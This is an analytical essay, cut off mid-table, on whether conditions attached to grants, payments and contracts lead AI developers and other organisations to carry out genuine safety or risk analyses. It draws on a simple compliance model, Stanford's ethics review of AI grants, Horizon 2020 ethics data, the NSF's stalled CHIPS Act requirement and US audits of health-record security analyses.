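# Whether conditions on public money get AI developers to carry out safety analyses

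## Why organisations skip safety analyses, and how money can be tied to doing them

Governments usually attach conditions to the money they spend. A university that accepts a research grant agrees to rules on accounting and the treatment of human subjects, and a company that sells software to a ministry agrees to rules on security. Some conditions require the recipient to study how its work could cause harm and to record what it finds. Public funders have imposed such requirements on hospitals, laboratories, local governments and arms suppliers. They have much less experience imposing them on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and it is unclear whether the approach would work there.

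The case for tying public money to safety analyses is that developers do not always use the safety methods they already know. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger reasons to use them. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but researchers have little evidence so far on how well those measures work over the long run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

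### Safety analyses and funding conditions

A safety analysis is a documented study of how a system or activity could cause harm, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. It is also called risk analysis, risk assessment or vulnerability assessment, depending on the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about a dozen overlapping definitions in its glossary entry for *risk analysis*. Under one that closely matches the meaning here, the analyst identifies the risks to a system's security, then determines their probability, their impact and the additional safeguards that would reduce that impact. Most of the others extend the study beyond the organisation's own operations and assets to individuals, other organisations and the nation. This wider scope matters because a firm can know far more about the risks to itself than about the risks it creates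 for other people.

The organisation may carry out the study itself (a self-assessment), or a body other than the funder or recipient may do it (a third-party assessment). Sometimes the funder sees only an attestation, a signed statement that the organisation has met the requirement. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already publish system cards with many of their models. These are mostly self-assessments, and they describe the developer's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

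A funding condition is a requirement that an organisation must meet to receive or keep a grant, payment or contract. Unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers, a funding condition doesn't bind an organisation that turns down the money, so its influence is limited by how much the organisation wants the money. Funders have four main ways to impose such conditions.

A grant condition is a term in the agreement under which a funder supports a project. US agencies attach general terms to all grants, further terms to particular programmes and, where a recipient looks risky, terms for that recipient alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025). An agency can pay a risky recipient in arrears, monitor it more closely, or refuse to let it start the next phase until it has shown acceptable performance. The last of these comes nearest to requiring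 a safety analysis before work continues, since a funder could withhold the second year's money until it had read the analysis. The agency has to tell the recipient why it is imposing the extra term and what the recipient must do to have it removed.

With an incentive payment, the organisation first does the analysis, then reports that it has done so, and then collects the money. A contract clause applies where the public body is a customer and the analysis is part of what the supplier has promised to deliver. Some clauses include a flow-down rule, which obliges the main contractor to pass the requirement on to its suppliers. This matters when the contractor has built its product on another company's AI model. Under an eligibility rule, an organisation cannot apply or bid without an analysis. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes a milder approach for AI, under which companies that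 meet preset benchmarks for risk assessment would find it easier to enter new markets and win public contracts.

The US Constitution limits the conditions that federal funders may set. The Supreme Court has read Congress's spending power broadly, but the government must give clear notice of a condition, and the condition must relate to the federal interest in the programme, must not be coercive, and must not force the recipient to violate another part of the Constitution. Lower courts have added that agencies may generally impose only conditions that Congress has authorised (Congressional Research Service, *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations*, 2026). A condition need not concern how the recipient spends the money (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Funding Conditions*). A funder could therefore ask an AI developer about risks outside the funded project, though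 the condition would still have to relate to the federal interest in the programme.

The threat to withdraw money can be weak because withdrawal for breaking a condition may be slow. Under the US laws against discrimination in federally funded programmes, an agency has to notify the recipient, seek voluntary compliance, offer a trial-like hearing, report to Congress and then wait 30 days before it can cut off funds. The threat can also be weak because funders may quickly withdraw money for unrelated reasons. The Congressional Research Service records that since 2025 the US administration has terminated billions of dollars in grants, more often because the awards did not fit its policies than because a recipient had broken a term. A recipient that may lose its grant anyway has less reason to spend money on keeping it.

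### Why a firm may skip an analysis that others want

A careful analysis takes skilled staff and computing time, and often delays the product. The firm bears all of this, but it also benefits from catching faults early and being able to reassure its customers. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the businesses that build on an AI model bear safety-related costs of their own, so they will pay the provider more for access to a safer model. The market by itself therefore produces some investment in safety.

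Companies invest too little in safety when the people who would be harmed are not their customers. They have weaker reasons to invest where harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, and many potential AI harms fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that enables someone to make intimate images of a person without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim.

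Lawsuits may give firms a reason to prevent moderate, traceable harms by making them pay for the damage, but they fail for very large harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any damage beyond that sum has no weight in its decisions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an extreme "judgment-proof problem", in which few if any parties could be held to account after a catastrophe. It proposes a compulsory government indemnity scheme that charges developers fees in proportion to the risk they create, so that they pay for that risk before any harm occurs.

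Competition also discourages safety analysis, because a developer that holds back a model for further testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Every developer can value safety and still release early with less evaluation, because each expects the others to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a collective-action problem that arises under some conditions. It cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the result. A funding condition can ease the problem if all the main rivals want the same money. If one of them does not, the condition slows down only those that do.

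### What a written finding can cost

If a firm does a safety analysis and finds something bad, it has three reasons to want nobody else to read the report.

Security is one reason to avoid a written safety analysis, because an account of a system's weak points can help attackers as well as the engineers who will fix them. A thorough analysis also has to describe how the product works, so a rival could use it to copy trade secrets. A written finding adds to legal liability too, because it helps a plaintiff show that the firm knew of a danger and did nothing. These motives deserve different treatment, since publishing a security weakness can hurt the public, while a document that surfaces in court mainly hurts the firm and may help the people it injured. An outsider often cannot tell which motive a firm has, because a firm that fears a lawsuit can also cite security.

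Economists have studied how liability affects the incentive to learn about risk since at least Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Bajtelsmit and Thistle added insurance to the problem in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2015). Information lowers the expected cost of accidents, but it may also reveal that the firm belongs in a worse risk class. They conclude that the information's value to society may even be negative.

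The best field evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged outside investigators to write a final report on a break-in, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers who allowed a report tended to edit it, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another kept out all recommendations, fearing that a client would carry out three of nine and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Court rulings in 2020 had made many of these lawyers doubt that attorney-client privilege, which keeps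 a client's communications with its lawyer out of court, would cover such reports.

Risk assessments and trial attacks, which firms commission before any break-in, are closer to safety analyses than reports written after one, and the interviewees were divided on them. Several lawyers tried to prevent assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, and one had told a security firm to leave a bad report in draft. Yet most interviewees thought that fear of disclosure deterred firms from this work more in theory than in practice, because the benefit of finding their own weak points far outweighs the risk that the document turns up in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is.

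That reassurance may apply less to AI. A firm that examines its own network is mainly protecting itself. An AI developer that examines whether outsiders could use its model to harm other people gains much less from the answer, so it has less reason to accept the legal risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers AI insurance, there is evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and no reason to expect AI to be different.

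Court cases over social media have made the risk visible. More than a decade ago, Meta hired social scientists to study how its services affected users. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, writes that such work "can become a liability", and cites a former executive who testified in two trials that the internal research seemed to contradict Meta's public statements. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta for alleged harm to children and teenagers, and a day later a California jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google. Carter (2026), in *Social Media’s Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubts that the verdicts will survive appeal.

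In a later trial in Nashville, lawyers for the state of Tennessee told jurors that Meta's own researchers had repeatedly warned of compulsive use among teenagers. Meta's lawyer answered that the company looks for problems so that it can fix them, according to The News International's *Meta accused of disregarding teen harm research in landmark child safety trial*. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should not release its user research, because he had learned from a famous leak that others would misrepresent it. These trials show that internal research can reach a jury, but they do not establish that any company has since done less of it.

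### A small model of the choice

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented and stand for millions of dollars.

A company can take public money on condition that it analyses the risks of a product. A genuine analysis costs c = 2 and brings the company a private benefit of b = 1. It also creates an exposure cost of d = 3, the loss the company expects from leaks, copying and lawsuits. Without the public money, a genuine analysis would leave the company 4 worse off (1 − 2 − 3), so the company would skip it, however much outsiders would gain.

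The public money is worth V = 5 in profit. If the company declines it, its payoff is 0. If it accepts and does genuine work, its payoff is V + b − c − d = 1. It can also accept and choose paper compliance, which means producing the required document or signature without doing the work it describes. That costs k = 0.1. With probability q, the funder detects the pretence, takes back the money and imposes a penalty of F = 5, so the expected payoff is V − k − q(V + F).

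Two inequalities follow:

- Genuine work beats declining the money when V > c + d − b. Here 5 exceeds 4, so it does.
- Genuine work beats paper compliance when q(V + F) > c + d − b − k. Here 10q must exceed 3.9, so q must exceed 0.39.

The funder would have to catch about two pretenders in five. Suppose that it keeps the analysis out of court and away from rivals, and that this cuts d to 1. The second inequality becomes 10q > 1.9, so a detection rate just above 0.19 is enough. To reach the same threshold with d still at 3, the funder would have to raise the penalty from 5 to about 15.5.

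| Money (V) | Exposure cost (d) | Detection (q) | Genuine work | Paper compliance | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.9 | Paper |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | Genuine work |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.9 | Genuine work |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.5 | Paper |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.6 | Declines the money |

The last two rows deal with a smaller sum. When V is 2 and the funder catches one pretender in five, the company takes the money and submits paperwork without doing the analysis. If inspection improves, the company turns down the money, because 2 is less than the net cost of an honest analysis, which is 4. A funder with little to offer can get a real analysis only by lowering that cost, part of which is exposure.

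Inspectors general (the independent auditors inside US federal departments), third-party assessors and whistleblowers can all raise q. Part of F comes from the False Claims Act, the US law that lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, recover money obtained by false statements. The company also influences q. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a seller who chooses how auditable to make an AI system and a buyer who chooses how closely to monitor it. The chance that usable evidence emerges after a harm rises with both. A regulator or purchaser can respond by setting a minimum standard in procurement, increasing penalties or building its own audit capacity.

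This complicates the case for protecting information. Secrecy that keeps a finding from plaintiffs and rivals lowers d, but if it also keeps the finding from inspectors, it lowers q, and the company goes back to paper analyses. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law shield the documents a firm produces while responding and, in exchange, require the firm to disclose specific evidence and analysis. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Developers could offer much of this by contract before any legislature acts, including a promise not to retaliate against critical findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate would remove the threat of a lawsuit and leave a cruder check in its place.

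A funding condition combines a subsidy with a possible fine, and the two have different side effects. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise spending on safety at no extra public cost, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at public expense. These results assume that the firms buying access to the AI model are all alike, but firms in real industries often differ.

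My small model is even cruder, because I left out the possibility of a half-hearted analysis and assumed that the funder never punishes honest work by mistake.

### Four tests

The evidence comes from ethics reviews for research grants, health-record payments, disaster-mitigation grants, defence and software contracts, water utilities and pathogen research, and the same four tests apply to each.

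Counts of signatures and submitted forms are poor evidence that an organisation did a safety analysis, because organisations that comply only on paper produce them too. Audits in which somebody asked for the analysis and looked at it are much better evidence.

A useful safety analysis finds the serious risks and gives somebody a reason to change something. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that without clear guidelines and standards, practitioners do not know what an adequate risk assessment of general-purpose AI looks like, and policymakers struggle to reward one. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, developers design their in-house evaluations more to confirm that a product is ready for launch than to find its failures. The paper argues more broadly that self-evaluation cannot ensure safety, however able the staff, a claim that can be partly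 checked against the record of self-assessment in other sectors.

Additionality is the share of the analyses that recipients would not have done without the condition. In the model, a company whose private benefit exceeds c + d does the analysis anyway, so the public money buys nothing new except perhaps a copy of the document. Measuring additionality requires comparing recipients either with themselves before the condition or with similar organisations that never faced it. Few programmes were set up to allow either comparison.

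Private incentives may lead recipients to tone down a finding, withhold it or avoid looking for it, and if the funder promises confidentiality, nobody may be able to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public disclosure combined with outside verification gives companies a stronger reason to follow good practice, because others can see when they depart from it. It also notes that transparency is only as useful as the information developers have, and a developer that never investigated a risk has nothing to disclose about it.

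## Ethics reviews required for research grants at Stanford and in the European Union

The most direct test involving AI so far comes from universities. Since 2020, Stanford University has withheld some AI research grants until the researchers have described the harm their work could do and a panel of colleagues has commented. The European Union requires less of each applicant for research funding but has thousands of applicants, and its records show how their own lists of ethical problems compare with experts' lists.

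### How Stanford holds back the money

US universities have institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Federal rules bar these boards from considering the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so they do not review most AI research, which studies algorithms. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe a second board, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which they designed to cover risks to society. The ESR has no legal authority, but it has influence because Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards AI grants, has agreed not to release the money until the ESR has finished with a project.

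The process has five steps:

1. The researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, often about a page long. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
2. The institute carries out its ordinary merit review and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
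3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a complementary discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, which the researchers never see, and write comments, which the researchers do see. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. Some researchers receive the comments and learn that the review is over. Others have to reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting.
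5. The board recommends for or against funding, and the institute makes the final decision.

The statement covers most of what a safety analysis should contain, but by design it puts little weight on how likely a harm is. In early rounds, researchers named a risk and then argued that it would probably not happen, so the board added the requirement to describe how they would reduce the risk.

The review of a project on sensing stress at work shows what the exchange between panellists and researchers could achieve. The researchers acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy and user agency seriously. When the panellists asked for specific design features, the researchers replied with plans to protect the project's data, which would not reduce the risk once a company had commercialised the technology.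 The researchers finally agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The board accepted this, although an employer who wants to monitor staff could ignore the papers.

In a larger project on AI tutors, a panellist's question revealed a technical fault. A system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might focus on the students most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout the project and to test the system with diverse groups.

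The panel pressed less hard on a project to analyse satellite and other remote-sensing data. The researchers had argued that authoritarian states already had the data for mass surveillance, so the project's models would add little risk. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption but did not ask for a reply.

### What the first-year evaluation measured

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29 per cent) at least once, and some projects changed as a result. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

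Every funded team wrote a statement because the institute required one for funding. The statements were often incomplete. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. They did so on 18 of the 25 projects that the board passed without asking for a reply, so a quick pass meant that the panel had little concern about the project, not that the statement was thorough. Researchers also tended to write about familiar matters, and 14 of the 35 statements discussed consent, data security or other issues that the institutional review board handles.

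A British research council had a similar problem when it required nanoscience applicants to submit a register of environmental, health, societal and ethical risks. Most applicants concentrated on relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed only the seed-grant holders, which left out the six large projects, all of which had gone through further discussion. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied, and the published charts add up to 26 people. Fifteen of them, or 58 per cent, agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 37 to 77 per cent in *Ethics and society review*, the journal version. All the respondents were willing to submit future proposals to the review,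 but 37 per cent of those whose projects had passed without a reply said they would do so only if the funder required it.

The interviews suggest that "influenced" often meant something mild. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change to their research, which in one case was reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

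Some evidence suggests that the researchers would not have done this work without the condition. Of the interviewees, 92 per cent had never been through another structured ethics review of this kind, and only three raised issues beyond the remit of an institutional review board when asked about research ethics. But most survey respondents had discussed ethics with someone in the previous month, so the condition may have added a written analysis and an expert reader to conversations already taking place.

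The study cannot show how much the review added, because it had no comparison group and did not measure attitudes beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and report that a few people had applied to the programme because it included the review. All the answers are self-reported, and grantees who hope to apply again have a reason to speak well of the process. The researchers were evaluating a process they had invented, using some of the institute's money, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews.

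The researchers had reasons to write more than boilerplate. One engineer said the team did not want to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms", and so set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology. In the previous section's model, the chance of detection was high because the readers knew the subject. The private benefit was also positive, since 73 per cent of survey respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. But another engineer, after several rounds of replies, called the process "a little bit like busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design.

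The evaluation measured promises that teams made before their research began, not whether they kept them. In 2021, the board was still arranging to ask grantees for updates in their annual reports.

### What the Stanford reviewers found later

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that, by November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, which together accounted for more than $67 million in funding. That is about $420,000 per proposal. Staff label the risks that researchers and panellists raise in every project. Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, the worsening of existing inequities in 60 per cent, loss of privacy in 45 per cent and harm from errors in the tool in 34 per cent. These figures show how often academics raised each risk when asked about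 harm, not how often the harm occurs.

One example in the letter concerns a model for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. While working through the sample risks in the statement form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the model to find and develop poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panellists thought that a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger safeguards. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the ESR voluntarily, and the ESR began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

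In this case the condition prompted an analysis that grew well beyond the requirement. But the people who run the programme chose the example to persuade a federal funder to adopt something similar, so it is not evidence of what usually happens.

### How applicants and experts compared in Horizon 2020

Horizon 2020 was the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and those who declared an issue also had to write an annex about it. Ethics experts then usually looked for issues themselves in the proposals on the funding list. They could clear a proposal with or without conditions, and in very rare cases the EU rejected one on ethical grounds.

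Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, compared the two sets of answers in two of the programme's most competitive schemes. These were the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for research training, and the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual investigators and their teams. Their data run from 2016 to 2019 and contain 4,936 proposals with conditional clearance. (The abstract gives 3,546, but in the text that is the number of proposals that needed no conditions, and the counts for the separate schemes add up to 4,936.)

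| Research field | Issues applicants listed | Issues experts listed | Experts' count divided by applicants' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 3,719 | 7,652 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2,916 | 6,055 | 2.1 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 1,367 | 4,576 | 3.3 |
| All fields | 8,002 | 18,283 | 2.3 |

Experts listed more than twice as many ethical issues as applicants did overall, and more than three times as many in physical sciences and engineering. This field is the most relevant to AI because it includes information science. Buljan and colleagues suggest that its applicants may not realise that testing a prototype or software on people raises ethical questions. The median number of issues per proposal stayed about the same from year to year, so there is no sign that applicants got better at filling in the checklist.

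The gap is smaller than these figures imply. Buljan and colleagues left out the 3,546 proposals that experts had passed without conditions, in which the applicants had either dealt with the issues properly or had none. If each of those proposals had raised one issue, and applicants and experts had agreed on it, the overall ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.9.

The researchers also treated the experts' list as correct. They had no access to the text of the proposals, so they could not check whether an issue was real or serious. Some of the widest gaps concerned work with countries outside the EU and environmental, health and safety rules. These areas often call for legal paperwork, so some applicants may have forgotten a permit rather than failed to see that a design was dangerous.

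Buljan and colleagues attribute the gap to poor awareness and recommend training. The form may also have played a part, since only applicants who ticked a box had to write an annex. The data do not show whether applicants were unaware of risks or left them out to avoid the extra work. This matters to funders because training will not help much with people who already know about a risk and prefer not to mention it.

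In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, recipients could meet more than 99 per cent of the experts' requirements after signing the grant agreement. At the ERC the figure was 26 per cent, so researchers usually had to satisfy the experts before signing. The ERC's approach is closer to Stanford's and should give the funder more leverage, but Buljan and colleagues had no evidence on whether it produced better results.

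Follow-up was rare in both. Experts asked for a later ethics check on 369 of the 4,936 projects (about one in thirteen). Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that funders and institutions should also examine research after it has happened. Without such checks, a funder knows little about whether applicants did what they promised.

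### The US plan for National Science Foundation grants

In August 2022, through Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress gave NSF's director 24 months to add similar questions to the instructions for grant applicants. Proposals would have to include ethical and societal considerations where applicable, and the director would take them into account in award decisions as he or she thought necessary.

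Under this permissive wording, applicants "may include" any readily foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, or an assertion that no such risks are apparent. The Stanford and EU results suggest that many applicants would choose the assertion, and that a good number of them would be wrong. Making the assertion would have no consequences for them unless a reviewer was competent to challenge it.

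NSF missed the 24-month deadline. On 27 August 2024, about two weeks after the deadline, it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) to ask the public how to carry out the section. It accepted answers until 13 December and has since marked the request as archived.

Respondents disagreed about who should read the answers. Stanford HAI proposed adding a question about harm to the existing "Broader Impacts" statement, in which applicants describe how their work will benefit society, and bringing in extra reviewers with relevant expertise. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, wanted a separate process because merit reviewers are chosen for their knowledge of a scientific field and may know little about ethics or security. COGR, an association of research institutions, urged NSF to see whether it could adapt existing risk assessments.

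Since then NSF's published plans have focused on other changes. In December 2025 a commission of the National Science Board, which sets the foundation's policy, recommended keeping the two existing review criteria and renaming "Broader Impacts" as "Societal Benefits" (COSSA, *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*). In mid-2026 NSF released a draft replacement for its whole proposal guide. The main changes listed in Cobb (2026), *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, include research security, immediate public access to papers and new rules on dangerous pathogen research, but not a requirement to discuss ethical and societal risks. Cobb describes only a selection of the changes, so the full draft could still contain one. The comment period closed on 24 August 2026 (Neely 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*).

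Section 10343 remains law, but none of these steps has put it into effect. A legislature's order that a funder impose a condition can fail if the funder does not add the condition to its forms.

### How far university evidence applies to companies

An academic who writes a candid ethics statement takes little risk. The work has usually not begun and the team plans to publish it, so the statement contains few trade secrets and no test results from a product already in use. In the model, the exposure cost d is close to zero. A modest grant and the wish not to look foolish in front of colleagues can then be enough to produce honest work. A company that sells an AI model would be recording the faults of something its customers rely on, and its lawyers would probably object. Stanford's results cannot show how the company would respond, because nobody in the programme had to decide whether to record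 such faults.

Reviewing a company is also harder. Stanford's panellists could read the whole research plan, and they found risks that the researchers had missed. An official reviewing a developer's analysis may know much less about the system than the developer does, and would need access to the model or its test results to do the same job.

Companies can also turn down public money more easily than academic researchers can. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry that their board threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers can take a rejected project to another funder. A company with plenty of private investors could do the same, which would weaken a condition on its public funding.

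Bernstein and colleagues report that some companies want to set up similar reviews, and suggest that companies could require teams to complete one before receiving scarce internal resources, such as positions for interns or permanent staff. That would give a company's reviewers some power over its product teams without public money, and the findings would stay inside the company.

The result most likely to apply to AI developers is that people miss a lot when they assess their own projects. Many engineers at AI companies trained in the same kinds of departments as the Horizon 2020 applicants with the widest gap, and their employers have commercial reasons, which academics mostly lack, to overlook a risk.

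## Security risk analyses required for US health-record payments

Doctors and hospitals resemble AI developers more than Stanford's applicants do, because a candid analysis would record faults in systems they already use. From 2011 the US government paid them to adopt electronic health records. To collect the money, they had to attest that they had analysed the security risks to their patients' data. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians took part, and several sets of federal auditors later checked what they had done. A privacy law already required the same analysis, so the case also gives some idea of the effect of adding payment to a legal duty.

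### The payments and the analysis

Congress created the payments in February 2009 through the HITECH Act, part of that year's economic stimulus law. They were available under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, and Medicaid, which serves people on low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees both programmes. Recipients had to show "meaningful use" of a certified record system, which meant using it in specified ways intended to improve care.

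A clinician who qualified in 2011 could collect up to $18,000 that year and $43,720 in total. Those who started later got less, and from 2015 Medicare cut the fees it paid to clinicians who did not qualify. These figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), an audit of the $6.09 billion that Medicare had paid to 250,470 clinicians by June 2014, or about $24,000 each.

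To claim a payment, a clinician logged on to a government website and attested to a list of measures. Many were percentages, such as sending more than 40 per cent of eligible prescriptions electronically. For the security measure, clinicians only had to answer yes or no to whether they had conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they had identified. They did not send in the analysis, but they had to keep supporting documents for six years in case of an audit.

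The measure took its standard from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. The rule calls for an accurate and thorough assessment, in which an organisation has to:

1. identify all the electronic patient information that it creates, receives, holds or sends;
2. identify the threats to that information and the weaknesses that could expose, corrupt or block access to it;
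3. estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and rate the risk;
4. update the analysis after security incidents and when its systems or operations change.

A companion duty, risk management, requires the organisation to reduce the risks to a reasonable level. Risk analysis and risk management together cover everything in a safety analysis. They also address harm to outsiders, since a data breach hurts patients as well as the provider that lost their records.

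HIPAA already applied to health-care providers, whether or not they sought the payments. The payment scheme added a reward, a signature requirement and a second group of auditors. CMS and its contractor checked claims for payment, while the HHS Office for Civil Rights enforced HIPAA.

### What the payment auditors checked

The inspector general's staff drew a simple random sample of 100 clinicians from the 250,470 and asked each for the documents behind their attestations. They found that 14 should not have received some or all of their payments. One of the 14 had reported on 90 days of patient visits instead of a full year, and another saw too few patients at places with a certified system. The other 12 lacked documents for at least one measure:

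| Missing document | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Security risk analysis | 6 |
| Report listing patients with a particular condition | 4 |
| Data on patient visits | 3 |

(The column adds up to 13 because one clinician lacked two of them.)

The auditors estimated from the 14 errors that CMS had wrongly paid $729 million, or 12 per cent of the total (90 per cent confidence interval $402 million to $1,056 million). The estimate covers every kind of error, and fewer than half of the 14 clinicians lacked a risk analysis, so it greatly overstates the amount paid to clinicians without one.

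Six missing analyses in 100 is a low rate, though the sample is small and the true rate could be from about 2 to 13 per cent. Some of the six clinicians may have done the analysis and lost the paperwork. But the sample excluded clinicians whom CMS's contractor had already audited, and they may have been more likely than average to lack an analysis, because CMS aimed many of its audits at the claims it considered riskiest.

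For hospitals the evidence is thinner. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reports that nearly 5 per cent of hospitals failed post-payment audits. The figures are HHS data from a security vendor's infographic and cover 651 audits from January 2011 to August 2014, about 94 per cent of them complete. The hospitals that failed faced repayments averaging about $1.1 million and totalling nearly $33 million, which implies about 30 hospitals. Becker's does not say why they failed, so some or all may have failed on measures unrelated to security.

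The inspector general blamed CMS for checking few documents and recommended that it review a random sample of claims and try to recover the $729 million. CMS agreed to reclaim the $291,222 paid in error to the sampled clinicians but only partly accepted the larger recommendations, arguing that it already ran audits targeted at high risks. The inspector general replied that those audits missed errors like those in the sample. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Report of $729M in Improper Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) warned recipients that a reckless attestation could also expose them to claims under the False Claims Act.

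Neither set of payment audits shows whether the analyses were good. The inspector general's staff recorded whether a clinician could produce one. CMS's own standard was low, at least in later years. In a list of suggested audit evidence for hospitals, CMS (2023) stated that "any documentation of an analysis will suffice". An auditor who applies that standard catches only recipients with no document. In the first section's model, the chance of detection q is then close to zero for anyone who has filled in a template, however many audits the agency carries out.

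### What the privacy auditors found when they read the analyses

The HITECH Act also required HHS to audit compliance with the privacy law. The Office for Civil Rights ran a pilot of 115 on-site audits in 2012 and a second round in 2016 and 2017. It assessed the content of risk analyses in both rounds.

In the pilot, 47 of the 59 health-care providers examined on security had no complete and accurate risk assessment, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2012 Audits of Covered Entity Compliance* (2013). The same was true of 20 of 35 health plans and two of seven clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. Many of these organisations had done some analysis, but Health Data Management's *What HHS/OCR Will Look for in HIPAA Compliance Audits*, which draws on comments from the office's director, reports that the analyses were often shallow and out of date.

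Vendors and trade articles have presented 47 out of 59, or "79 per cent", as the share of providers that failed audits of their health-record payments. The number appears to come from this pilot, which audited compliance with the privacy law, not claims for payment. It describes the quality of risk analyses among 59 providers and cannot be read as a rate for the whole sector. The auditors picked organisations ranging from practices with revenues below $50 million to systems above $1 billion, and 11 of the 61 providers in the pilot were in the top band, according to a later presentation by the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2013).

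The second round used a larger pool and a random draw within categories of organisation. The auditors asked 63 "covered entities", mostly providers, and 41 "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for them, to send in their risk analyses and related policies within ten working days. They rated each from 1 to 5. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives these results for the covered entities:

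| Rating | Meaning | Risk analysis | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Substantially meets the criteria | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | Some effort, but inadequate | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | Negligible effort | 21 | 28 |
| 5 | No evidence of a serious attempt | 13 | 16 |

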